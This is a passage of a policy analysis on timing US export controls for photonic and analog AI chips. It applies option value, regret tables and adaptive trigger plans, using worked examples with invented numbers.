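A common argument for acting early is that a government can repeal a rule later but can't recall machines that have already been sold. The claim about machines is largely right, since DUV machines bought in 2024 may still be making chips in the 2040s if their owners can get parts and maintenance. The problem is smaller for memory chips, because buyers use up their stock, and for rented computing, because the data centre's operator can cut off access.

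The first part leaves out that customers find new suppliers while a rule is in force, and those suppliers may keep them after it ends. Brokat used encryption to enter internet banking and then expanded into other kinds of electronic commerce. Chinese toolmakers have won a growing share of their home market under the current controls, and they won't give it back if ASML can sell freely again. Repeal can also take a long time, as satellite makers found. But American satellite companies recovered much of their market share, so the loss of customers is not always permanent.

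Whether acting too early or too late is the harder mistake to undo therefore depends on the product and on who else can supply it. The argument for acting early is weaker for photonic processors than it was for immersion lithography, because China is already developing them and no known machine or material gives Western governments similar control over their production.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

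Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. People write less about successful controls, which may even look unnecessary because the danger never appears. Hardly anybody studies the technologies that officials considered controlling but had no reason to regret leaving alone.

Suppose officials made 200 decisions about whether to control a technology and got 20 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. If all 20 mistakes became famous but only 9 of the 180 good decisions did, 20 of the 29 famous cases, or 69%, would be mistakes. Adding more famous cases would not fix this, because they would be selected in the same way.

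The cases are also hard to classify. Encryption controls caused some delay and some commercial harm, so whether they count as a success depends on how one weighs the two. The 2024 rules on quantum computers and GAAFETs are too recent to judge.

A fairer study would start from a list that officials drew up before they knew the outcomes, such as the 14 categories of technology that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in 2018. It would follow every category, including those that nobody controlled. But with a sample of only 14, if two were errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

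## When waiting is worth more than acting

A government that is unsure whether to control photonic processors can wait, learn more and then decide. Waiting makes sense if the new information is worth more than the effectiveness a control loses by coming late.

### Option value

Economists first worked this out for land development that cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if a government will soon know more about what a forest is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit because the government can still clear it later. Comparing the expected values of preserving and clearing based on current knowledge leaves this benefit out. Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

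Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait and see whether the price of its product will fall, so it may do better to delay building one even if it looks profitable.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches are formally equivalent. Both need a decision-maker who will learn something by waiting and can still act on it. The gain from keeping the decision open is its option value:

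option value = expected cost of the best choice fixed today − expected cost of choosing after the news

Option value cannot be negative if the decision-maker uses the news sensibly, because anyone can ignore news that doesn't help.

### Irreversibility on both sides

In the forest example only one of the two choices is irreversible, but with export controls both are, at least in part. If a government acts early, its companies may lose customers and goodwill that repealing the rule won't bring back, as American satellite makers found for some years. If it waits, the machines and know-how may already have spread by the time it acts.

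Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how these two effects work against each other. In his example, a pollution policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether the pollution does 50% less harm than expected or 50% more. Waiting is better by $87 million, because the government can avoid spending the $2 billion if the harm proves low. If the pollution stays in the environment for longer, however, acting at once is better by $162 million.

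Pindyck also lets the government adopt the policy at any time. Under his main assumptions, it should then act only once the expected benefits are more than twice the cost.

Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* finds that the sunk costs and political inflexibility that come with acting often affect the best policy more than the irreversible environmental damage that comes with waiting. Political inflexibility matters for export controls too, especially if Congress writes them into law.

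### Models of AI regulation

Economists have used the same ideas to ask how fast society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Under the model's assumptions, adoption should often be slower if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

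That model assumes that an absence of bad news is reassuring. The assumption is weaker for Chinese photonics, where a successful test might never become public.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add that people also learn about a technology by using it, but that use may be impossible to undo. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up the technology in each period and revise the cap as it learns. The cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. Their *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about quotas on research and development.

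A cap works only on a company the regulator can control, such as an American photonics company or a Malaysian data centre that needs American chips.

Waiting also has to produce information. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, argues that the case for pausing AI depends on learning about its harms during the pause. Likewise, a government that delays a photonics control gains little unless it follows the technology in the meantime.

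### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can impose a control now, or wait and decide in a second period.

- The chance of a hardware shift is 5%.
- A shift does 100 units of damage if there is no control.
- The control costs 10 units whenever the government imposes it.
- It prevents 40% of the damage if imposed now, but only 25% if imposed later.

If the control's 10 units stood for $30 billion, the figure used earlier to illustrate the cost of wider equipment controls, the damage would be $300 billion.

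| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | 10 + 0.05 × 60 | 13 |
| **Never act** | 0.05 × 100 | 5 |
| **Wait for a perfect warning** | 0.05 × (10 + 75) | 4.25 |
| **Wait, with a cheap hedge** | 0.2 + 0.05 × (10 + 60) | 3.7 |

Acting now is the worst policy by a wide margin. The government pays 10 for certain to prevent damage of 40 that has a one-in-twenty chance of happening, so it avoids only 2 in damage on average. Even a control that prevented all the damage would not be worth it, because it would cost 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

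If the government waits for a perfect warning, it pays for the control only when a shift is coming. It then spends 10 to prevent damage of 25, a net gain of 15. A shift comes 5% of the time, so the option value, which is the average gain over never acting, is 0.75.

Waiting beats acting now by 8.75, but only 0.75 of that comes from being able to learn before deciding. Never acting beats acting now by the other 8, because the control costs too much for such an unlikely event. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a similar finding from Costa Rica, where option value mattered much less to decisions about forests than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

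The chance of a shift would have to be above 40% for acting now to beat waiting. If no shift comes, a government that acted now has wasted 10. If one does come, the early control prevents 15 more damage than a late one would. The two balance when the chance is p:

10 × (1 − p) = 15 × p, so p = 0.4

Acting now is better than never acting if the chance of a shift away from CMOS is above 25%. But if the chance were 30%, an official who compared only those two policies would impose the control too early, because waiting would be better still.

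The cheap hedge costs 0.2 and keeps a later control as effective as an early one. It prevents another 15 of damage in 5% of cases, or 0.75 on average, for a net gain of 0.55. It is worthwhile if the chance of a shift is above about 1.3%. A government with the hedge has no reason to act before the warning comes, however likely a shift is, because waiting no longer weakens the control.

### When the warning is unreliable

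Suppose instead that the warning catches 70% of shifts and gives a false alarm in 10% of futures without a shift. Of 1,000 possible futures, 50 would include a shift. The warning would catch 35 of those shifts, miss 15, and give 95 false alarms.

If the government imposed the control after every alarm, its expected cost would be:

0.035 × 85 + 0.015 × 100 + 0.095 × 10 ≈ 5.4

Imposing a late control after every alarm costs more than never acting, which costs 5. That total counts the shifts the alarms catch, the shifts they miss and the false alarms. Only 35 of the 130 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the chance of a shift to 27%. A late control costs 10 and prevents 25 in losses if a shift happens, so it is worth imposing only if the chance of a shift is above 40%.

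A sensible official would therefore ignore this alarm, and the expected cost would return to 5. The extra 0.4 comes from committing to an automatic trigger, a signpost value at which a pre-agreed response begins. A trigger can keep officials from hesitating, but this one would make them act on weak evidence.

Investigating each alarm before acting would help. If investigations confirmed 90% of real alarms and 20% of false ones, the government would act in 63% of cases where a shift occurs and only 2% of cases where none does.

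| Warning | Expected cost without the hedge | Expected cost with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 4.25 | 3.7 |
| **Unreliable** | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| **Unreliable, with a second check** | 4.7 | 4.4 |

If the second check is free and quick, as the calculation assumes, it makes waiting better than never acting, although the government misses more shifts than before. With the unreliable warning alone, the hedge is not worth buying, because the government would rarely use the later control well enough to justify spending even 0.2.

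### Larger losses and weaker controls

The ranking changes if a shift would do much more damage. These figures assume a perfect warning and keep everything else the same:

| Damage from a shift | Never act | Act now | Wait | Wait with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 1.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| **100** | 5 | 13 | 4.25 | 3.7 |
| **1,000** | 50 | 40 | 38 | 30.7 |
| **2,000** | 100 | 70 | 75.5 | 60.7 |

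If the damage would be 30, a late control would cost 10 to prevent damage of 7.5, so the government would not use it even after a perfect warning. If the damage would be 1,000, acting now is better than never acting, but waiting is still slightly better than acting now. Acting now becomes better than waiting when the damage reaches about 1,270, or 127 times the control's cost. Someone who thinks a few months of AI lead could be decisive might accept a damage estimate that high.

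If the damage rises to 1,000, waiting for the unreliable warning costs 42.6, compared with 40 for acting now. Most of the increase in the cost of waiting comes from missed shifts, because a false alarm still costs only 10. Waiting with the hedge is still the best of the three options, at 37.5.

The control's effectiveness matters just as much. If a shift would cause damage of 100, a late control that prevents less than 10% of it is not worth imposing even when the shift is certain. If an early control prevented all the damage and a late one prevented 25%, acting now would be better than waiting whenever the chance of a shift was above about 12%.

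An export ban could prevent very little of the damage from a Chinese processor made without American technology, whether imposed early or late. If it prevented only 5%, it would cost 10 and prevent at most 5 in damage. The ban would not be worth imposing at any probability, and the option to impose it later would have no value. Officials would do better to keep other responses open, such as safety rules for data centres that apply to any processor.

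The case for acting early is stronger if the control is reversible. If the government imposed the control now and repealed it on learning that no shift was coming, it would have to recover 92% of the cost, using the original numbers, for acting now to match waiting. Pindyck also finds that acting early can become the better choice if most of the cost is recoverable. The five-year limit in the House version of the MATCH Act would make repeal more likely, but it would not bring back customers who had switched to Chinese toolmakers.

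### How well the assumptions hold

The example assumes a single government that can act whenever it likes. In reality, the Bureau of Industry and Security, Congress and several allies would have a say in a late control. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cautions that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later. If the late control had no effect without allies' agreement, and they would agree only half the time, the option value would fall from 0.75 to about 0.38.

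The example also assumes that the 5% probability is known. Someone who believed 1% and someone who believed 10% would both wait rather than act now, but they would disagree about the hedge, which saves an average of 0.15 at 1% and 1.5 at 10%. Choosing without an agreed probability requires other methods.

An early control could make a shift away from CMOS more likely by encouraging Chinese companies to look for substitutes. If it raised the chance of a shift from 5% to 8%, the expected cost of acting now would rise from 13 to 14.8.

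Waiting can provoke a response too. Companies that expect a control may stockpile equipment, as Chinese buyers reportedly did with high-bandwidth memory, making a later control less effective. If US officials announced that an independent test on a large language model would trigger a control, a Chinese company might keep its test results secret. Officials could share the trigger with allies without publishing it, though a secret trigger is easier to abandon once it is met.

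The last assumption, that the warning arrives in time, is probably the weakest. Suppose the control would prevent 40% of the damage today and loses three percentage points each year, so that it would prevent 25% in five years. If the warning came two years late, the control would prevent 19%, and the cost of waiting would rise modestly, from 4.25 to 4.55.

If officials took six years to write the rule, about as long as they took for quantum computers, the control's effectiveness would fall from 25% to 7%, below the 10% needed to make it worth imposing. At that pace, even an excellent warning would be useless if officials waited for it before starting to write the rule.

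### Which real measures resemble the cheap hedge

According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company's small trial of AI has value only if it improves what the company can do when it makes its main decision. The same test applies to a hedge. It should either make a later control more effective or make the warning of a hardware shift more reliable.

Several of the measures discussed earlier could make a later control more effective:

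- **Draft definitions** for analog precision and for chips with no counted area would save time and leave fewer gaps.
- **Agreements with allies** could settle in advance what evidence would lead the Netherlands, Belgium or Germany to adopt the same control. These may be the most valuable preparation, because negotiations are slow and several of the likely equipment suppliers are European.
- **Authority over rented computing** in cooperating countries would need a new law, so it is cheap in money but not in political effort.

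Reports on large tool orders and on the speed of accelerators in data centres would improve the warning. A public laboratory could also buy photonic cards when they go on sale and test them on large models, which would provide the second check in the example.

The price of 0.2 is probably too high for most of these measures. On the scale where the control costs $30 billion, 0.2 equals $600 million, far more than a small team of specialists would need. Given a perfect warning, a $30 million programme would pay for itself if it raised the effectiveness of a late control from 25% to 25.2%. The example also assumes that drafting and monitoring would preserve all 15 percentage points of effectiveness, which is much less certain. At the full price of 0.2, they would have to preserve at least four points to pay for themselves.

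Even a small ban on photonic equipment that few companies buy would carry a risk. It would encourage Chinese toolmakers to make their own equipment, and this effect could outlast the ban, leaving less for a later control to restrict.

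## Choosing a policy when the odds are disputed

An official who puts the chance of a hardware shift at 1% will disagree with one who puts it at 10% about how much to spend on preparing for it, and new evidence is unlikely to settle the argument soon. They may still agree on a policy if they compare how badly each option could turn out before they debate the probabilities.

In the RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. Photonics raises all three problems. Engineers disagree about its prospects, nobody has a rigorous estimate of the odds, and the American and Dutch governments attach different weights to ASML's lost sales.

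### How robust decision making works

The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to maximize expected value or minimize expected cost, as in the earlier example of waiting for a warning, which assumed a 5% chance of a shift. This works well if people accept the probabilities. If they don't, they may argue about them indefinitely, or settle on a best guess and adopt a policy that fails if the guess is wrong.

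The RAND team's alternative, robust decision making, is a search for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. The analysis has five steps:

1. **List the parts of the problem.** These are the available policies, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the standards by which different people will judge the results, and the relationships that connect them.
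2. **Try each policy in many futures.** The RAND team used a computer to generate anything from hundreds to millions of them. A small group can also reason through a few by hand.
3. **Find where each policy fails.** Analysts search for futures in which it does much worse than some alternative.
4. **Revise the policy and test it again.** The revision often makes it adaptive, so that it changes as new information arrives.
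5. **Compare the trade-offs that remain.** Decision-makers see which futures the surviving policy handles badly, and how likely those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

The measure of failure is regret, which for costs is:

regret = cost of the chosen policy − cost of the best policy for that future

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy they tested, from staying on course to a crash effort, failed in some plausible futures. They then tried a policy that set a ten-year environmental target and adjusted its efforts every year to reach it, but this failed in futures where the target proved too expensive. When they added a cost limit, the policy did well in most futures by four different standards for a good outcome. They tested it again with surprises that colleagues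 had invented to make it fail. The team presented the exercise as a demonstration of the method, not as advice on the environment.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this kind for chip controls. The nearest security case may be *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016), which used the method to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy that worked in a wide range of futures.

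Robust decision making has been proposed for AI policy, but there are few results. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends it because AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and barely address what happens if prevention fails. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reasons through four futures in which AI accidents cost more or less and concludes that resilience is a good hedge, but does not run a formal analysis. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the web forum LessWrong, states that its author knew of nobody simulating large numbers of futures for AI governance.

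### An illustrative regret table

A small example with invented numbers can show what such an analysis of chip controls would involve. It compares four policies:

- **Keep present controls** and do nothing more.
- **Monitor with triggers**, so that agreed responses begin if certain signposts appear.
- **Restrict tools now**, including those for mature nodes and photonics.
- **Move weight to data-centre oversight**, using measures that apply to any processor.

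In the first of four futures, there is no shift. In the second, a photonic or analog processor competes with GPUs but needs leading-edge factories, so this is not a hardware shift in the strict sense. In the third, older factories can make such a processor. In the fourth, optical links make older digital chips competitive.

The table shows the cost of each policy in each future, in arbitrary units. The "no shift" column shows the cost of the policy itself, and anything above that in the other columns is damage the policy fails to prevent.

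| Cost | No shift | New processor, advanced fabs | New processor, older fabs | Optical links, older chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep present controls** | 0 | 15 | 100 | 40 |
| **Monitor with triggers** | 1 | 5 | 80 | 25 |
| **Restrict tools now** | 20 | 35 | 70 | 40 |
| **Data-centre oversight** | 8 | 12 | 90 | 30 |

Monitoring does well against a processor from advanced fabs because governments could still restrict it through TSMC once they noticed it and corrected their definitions. Restricting tools in China would not affect that processor. Oversight does poorly against a processor from older fabs because American inspectors cannot enter Chinese data centres. The table assigns no cost to a triggered response, so it somewhat overstates how well monitoring does.

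Subtracting the lowest cost in each column gives the regrets:

| Regret | No shift | New processor, advanced fabs | New processor, older fabs | Optical links, older chips | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep present controls** | 0 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| **Monitor with triggers** | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | **10** |
| **Restrict tools now** | 20 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| **Data-centre oversight** | 8 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

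Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the choice under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed around 1950. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, uses the rule to choose among policies when models of the climate and economy give different results.

Comparing policies only by their worst-case cost would favour a different policy, restricting tools. Every policy has its highest cost if older fabs can make the new processor, so that column alone would decide the choice. Regret gives weight to a future only to the extent that the choice of policy changes the cost there.

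If China agreed to mutual inspections of large data centres, oversight would work much better against a processor from older fabs, and its cost in that future might fall from 90 to 50. At 50, it would be the lowest cost in the column, so the regrets of the other policies would rise. The maximum regret of oversight would fall to 8, while that of monitoring would rise to 30. Oversight would move from second place to well ahead of monitoring, even though monitoring's costs had not changed.

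The choice between these two policies therefore depends on whether China would agree to inspections, which has little to do with photonics. In the revision step, an analyst would look for a policy that does well whether or not China agrees. For example, officials could monitor while drafting data-centre rules and an inspection offer to use if a trigger is met. Suppose this policy costs 3 where monitoring alone costs 1. If China refuses inspections, its costs in the other futures are the same as those of monitoring. If China agrees, it costs 55 against a processor from older fabs. Its maximum regret is then 10 if China refuses and 5 if China agrees, which matches or beats the best of the original policies in both cases.

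### Bringing the probabilities back

The same cost table can show how much the disputed odds matter. Suppose one official gives each of the three futures with new hardware a 1% chance, and another gives each a 4% chance:

| Expected cost | 1% each | 4% each |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep present controls** | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| **Monitor with triggers** | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| **Restrict tools now** | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| **Data-centre oversight** | 9.1 | 12.3 |

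They disagree about whether monitoring is worthwhile, which depends on whether each kind of shift has more than about a 2% chance. But both would reject restricting tools now. If the only possible shift were to a processor made in older fabs, its probability would have to be about two-thirds before restricting tools was better than monitoring. Officials can judge that the actual probability is far lower without knowing it exactly.

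*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) points out that minimizing expected regret ranks policies the same way as minimizing expected cost, because the best cost in each future does not depend on the policy being assessed. Minimax regret can rank them differently because it compares only each policy's largest regret across the possible futures, regardless of their odds. It therefore favours monitoring even for an official who thinks new hardware is so unlikely that monitoring would waste money.

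The choice of policy can depend as much on how heavily an official weighs the damage as on the odds. If the official triples that weight, restricting tools has the smallest maximum regret, at 52 compared with 68 for monitoring. A robust policy should do tolerably well under both the original and the tripled weight, and neither restricting tools nor monitoring clearly does.

### The judgments hidden in the table

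Choosing which futures to include is a judgment about what is likely. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Here, the future with older fabs determines the maximum regret of monitoring. A critic might add a future in which tool restrictions provoke China to look for alternatives and it finds them, which would make restricting tools look worse.

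Lempert and colleagues prefer to include too many futures, because a missing one can hide a serious weakness and analysts can remove an absurd one later. This is sensible while analysts are looking for weaknesses. But if they then use Savage's rule, which picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, a single far-fetched disaster can decide the result. The RAND report acknowledges this problem, and its looser test of small regret across a wide range of futures partly avoids it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) shows that this test, which philosophers call robust satisficing, can be formulated in several ways.

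The list of policies can also be manipulated, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change which policy wins. Suppose a supporter of tool restrictions adds a sweeping embargo that supposedly costs 45 in every future and prevents all the damage. The embargo has a maximum regret of 45, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it lowers the best cost against a processor from older fabs from 70 to 45, which raises the maximum regret of monitoring to 35. The maximum regret of restricting tools stays at 30, and that policy moves from joint last to first.

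Analysts can guard against this by letting opponents of each policy propose futures and options, then publishing the results with and without those additions. If the top-ranked policy changes with every addition, the table does little to settle the choice, but it does show what people disagree about.

### Planning a route instead of a single choice

In a regret table, a government chooses a policy once. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) instead describes a way to plan a sequence of actions. Haasnoot and colleagues developed the method for water management in the Rhine delta, where nobody knows how fast the climate will change or how people will use the land.

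The planners first ask under what conditions each action would stop meeting its objective. They call those conditions an adaptation tipping point, and the date they arrive the action's "sell-by date". A dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 40 years or in 60. The date only has to be roughly right. The planners then draw a diagram, like a metro map, that shows which actions remain available when an earlier one reaches its tipping point.

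In one example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four alternatives would then work for the rest of the century, one would last only about five more years, and one would work unless a particular climate scenario came true. The five-year option may be a poor buy even if it is cheap, because planners would soon have to replace it.

A map for chip controls might start with the present rules. Their definitions would stop being adequate once somebody could sell competitive photonic or analog processors that 3A090 does not cover. New definitions would work if those processors still needed TSMC or American technology. If a Chinese company could make them without either, the remaining options would be data-centre oversight and negotiation. Tool restrictions might help until Chinese suppliers could replace the restricted machines.

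The International Center for Law & Economics' *US export controls on AI and semiconductors* also argues that chip controls need to adapt because the technology's path is uncertain. Adapting them requires a plan for when to revise them, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that prominent AI governance frameworks provide for revision without specifying what information should prompt it.

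### A sample trigger plan

The plan below is only an illustration, and its thresholds are judgments. Each row lapses on its expiry date unless the responsible body renews it.

| Signpost | Trigger | Response | Lead time | Expires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent test** | A public laboratory confirms that a non-CMOS system runs a large language model at no more than twice the cost of current GPUs | Adopt new definitions of analog precision and counted chip area | 3 months, if already drafted | End of 2029 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
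| **Production in an older fab** | A fab starts 5,000 six-inch wafers a month for non-CMOS processors | Require licences for specialised tools that only allied companies can supply | 1 year | End of 2030 | The Bureau and the supplier countries' governments |
| **Data-centre purchases** | Non-CMOS processors exceed 1% of China's AI inference chips | Make data centres report every type of accelerator, and propose mutual inspections | 2 years | End of 2029 | Congress for reporting, the president for negotiations |
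| **Optical links** | A cluster of 28 nm chips trains a large model at no more than twice the cost of a GPU cluster | Apply performance limits to linked chips as a group | 6 months | End of 2028 | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The wafer threshold follows from the earlier estimate for the CHIPX line in Wuxi. At the same generous yield, a year's output at 5,000 wafers a month would supply as much computing power as 50,000 to 100,000 H100s.

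The longer a response takes, the lower officials should set the trigger for it. Suppose output of the new hardware doubles every year and would seriously weaken the controls at the equivalent of 400,000 H100s a year. A response that takes two years has to begin when output reaches 100,000, and one that takes six years has to begin at about 6,000, when the hardware is still hard to tell from a failed experiment. Drafting rules in advance shortens the response, so officials can wait for better evidence. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for AI policy in general, arguing that governments take so long to build the capacity to govern well that waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

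Expiry dates matter because the comparisons go out of date. A system that matches the GPUs of 2026 may be of no interest in 2030. Expiry dates also require officials to consider whether monitoring is still worthwhile if nothing has happened.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish several kinds of triggered action, from small corrections to a complete reassessment when the plan's main assumptions fail. Most rows here list corrections. If the independent test and the production trigger were both met, and the maker used no American technology, officials should reassess the whole approach, because the assumption behind the factory controls would have failed.

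### Lobbying, warning and failure to act

There is still little evidence that pathways work. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on a simulated version of the Dutch problem and concluded that it deserved further trials. Chip controls are also a harder case because companies and foreign governments, unlike the sea, can respond to a plan.

**Companies would lobby over the triggers.** A toolmaker would want a high production threshold, and an American photonics company might want one that affects only its Chinese competitors. Mengesha expects organisations to resist written triggers because they reduce flexibility, and warns that regulated companies could capture the process of choosing scenarios.

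Pressure can continue after the rules are in place. Rhodium relays reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American computing, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. These reports do not establish that the contact caused the pause, but they show why one body should confirm a trigger and another should hear companies' complaints. For example, a public laboratory could certify the test result and publish its method.

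**Announcing a trigger would warn the companies it targets.** A company could hide test results, stockpile tools, keep its output just below the threshold, or split production among several fabs.

How much advance warning matters depends on the planned response. A Chinese company gains a good deal from knowing that a tool ban is coming, but little from knowing that Washington has drafted a definition of analog precision. Officials could therefore publish the plans for definitions and data-centre reporting, and share the tool-ban plan only with allies. Mengesha proposes a similar approach, a registry where AI companies and government agencies would file "if-then" plans in advance. Many readers could have access to the scenarios, while the planned responses stayed restricted.

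**Governments may do nothing when a trigger is met.** They might fear angering Beijing before a summit, or the officials who wrote the plan might have left. Rhodium expects American policy to continue without a clear direction, partly because of fears of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. Mengesha's registry would let organisations post a bond that they would lose if they didn't follow their plans, but it is hard to see who could collect one from the US government.

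An automatic response would commit officials to acting on false alarms, so a better rule would require them to decide whether to act. Congress could require the responsible body to decide within 60 days of a confirmed trigger and to explain any refusal to the relevant committees. Officials could still refuse for bad reasons, but they would have to do so openly. Rehearsing the response beforehand would also help, because an agency may otherwise discover only after the trigger that it lacks the staff or legal authority to carry it out.
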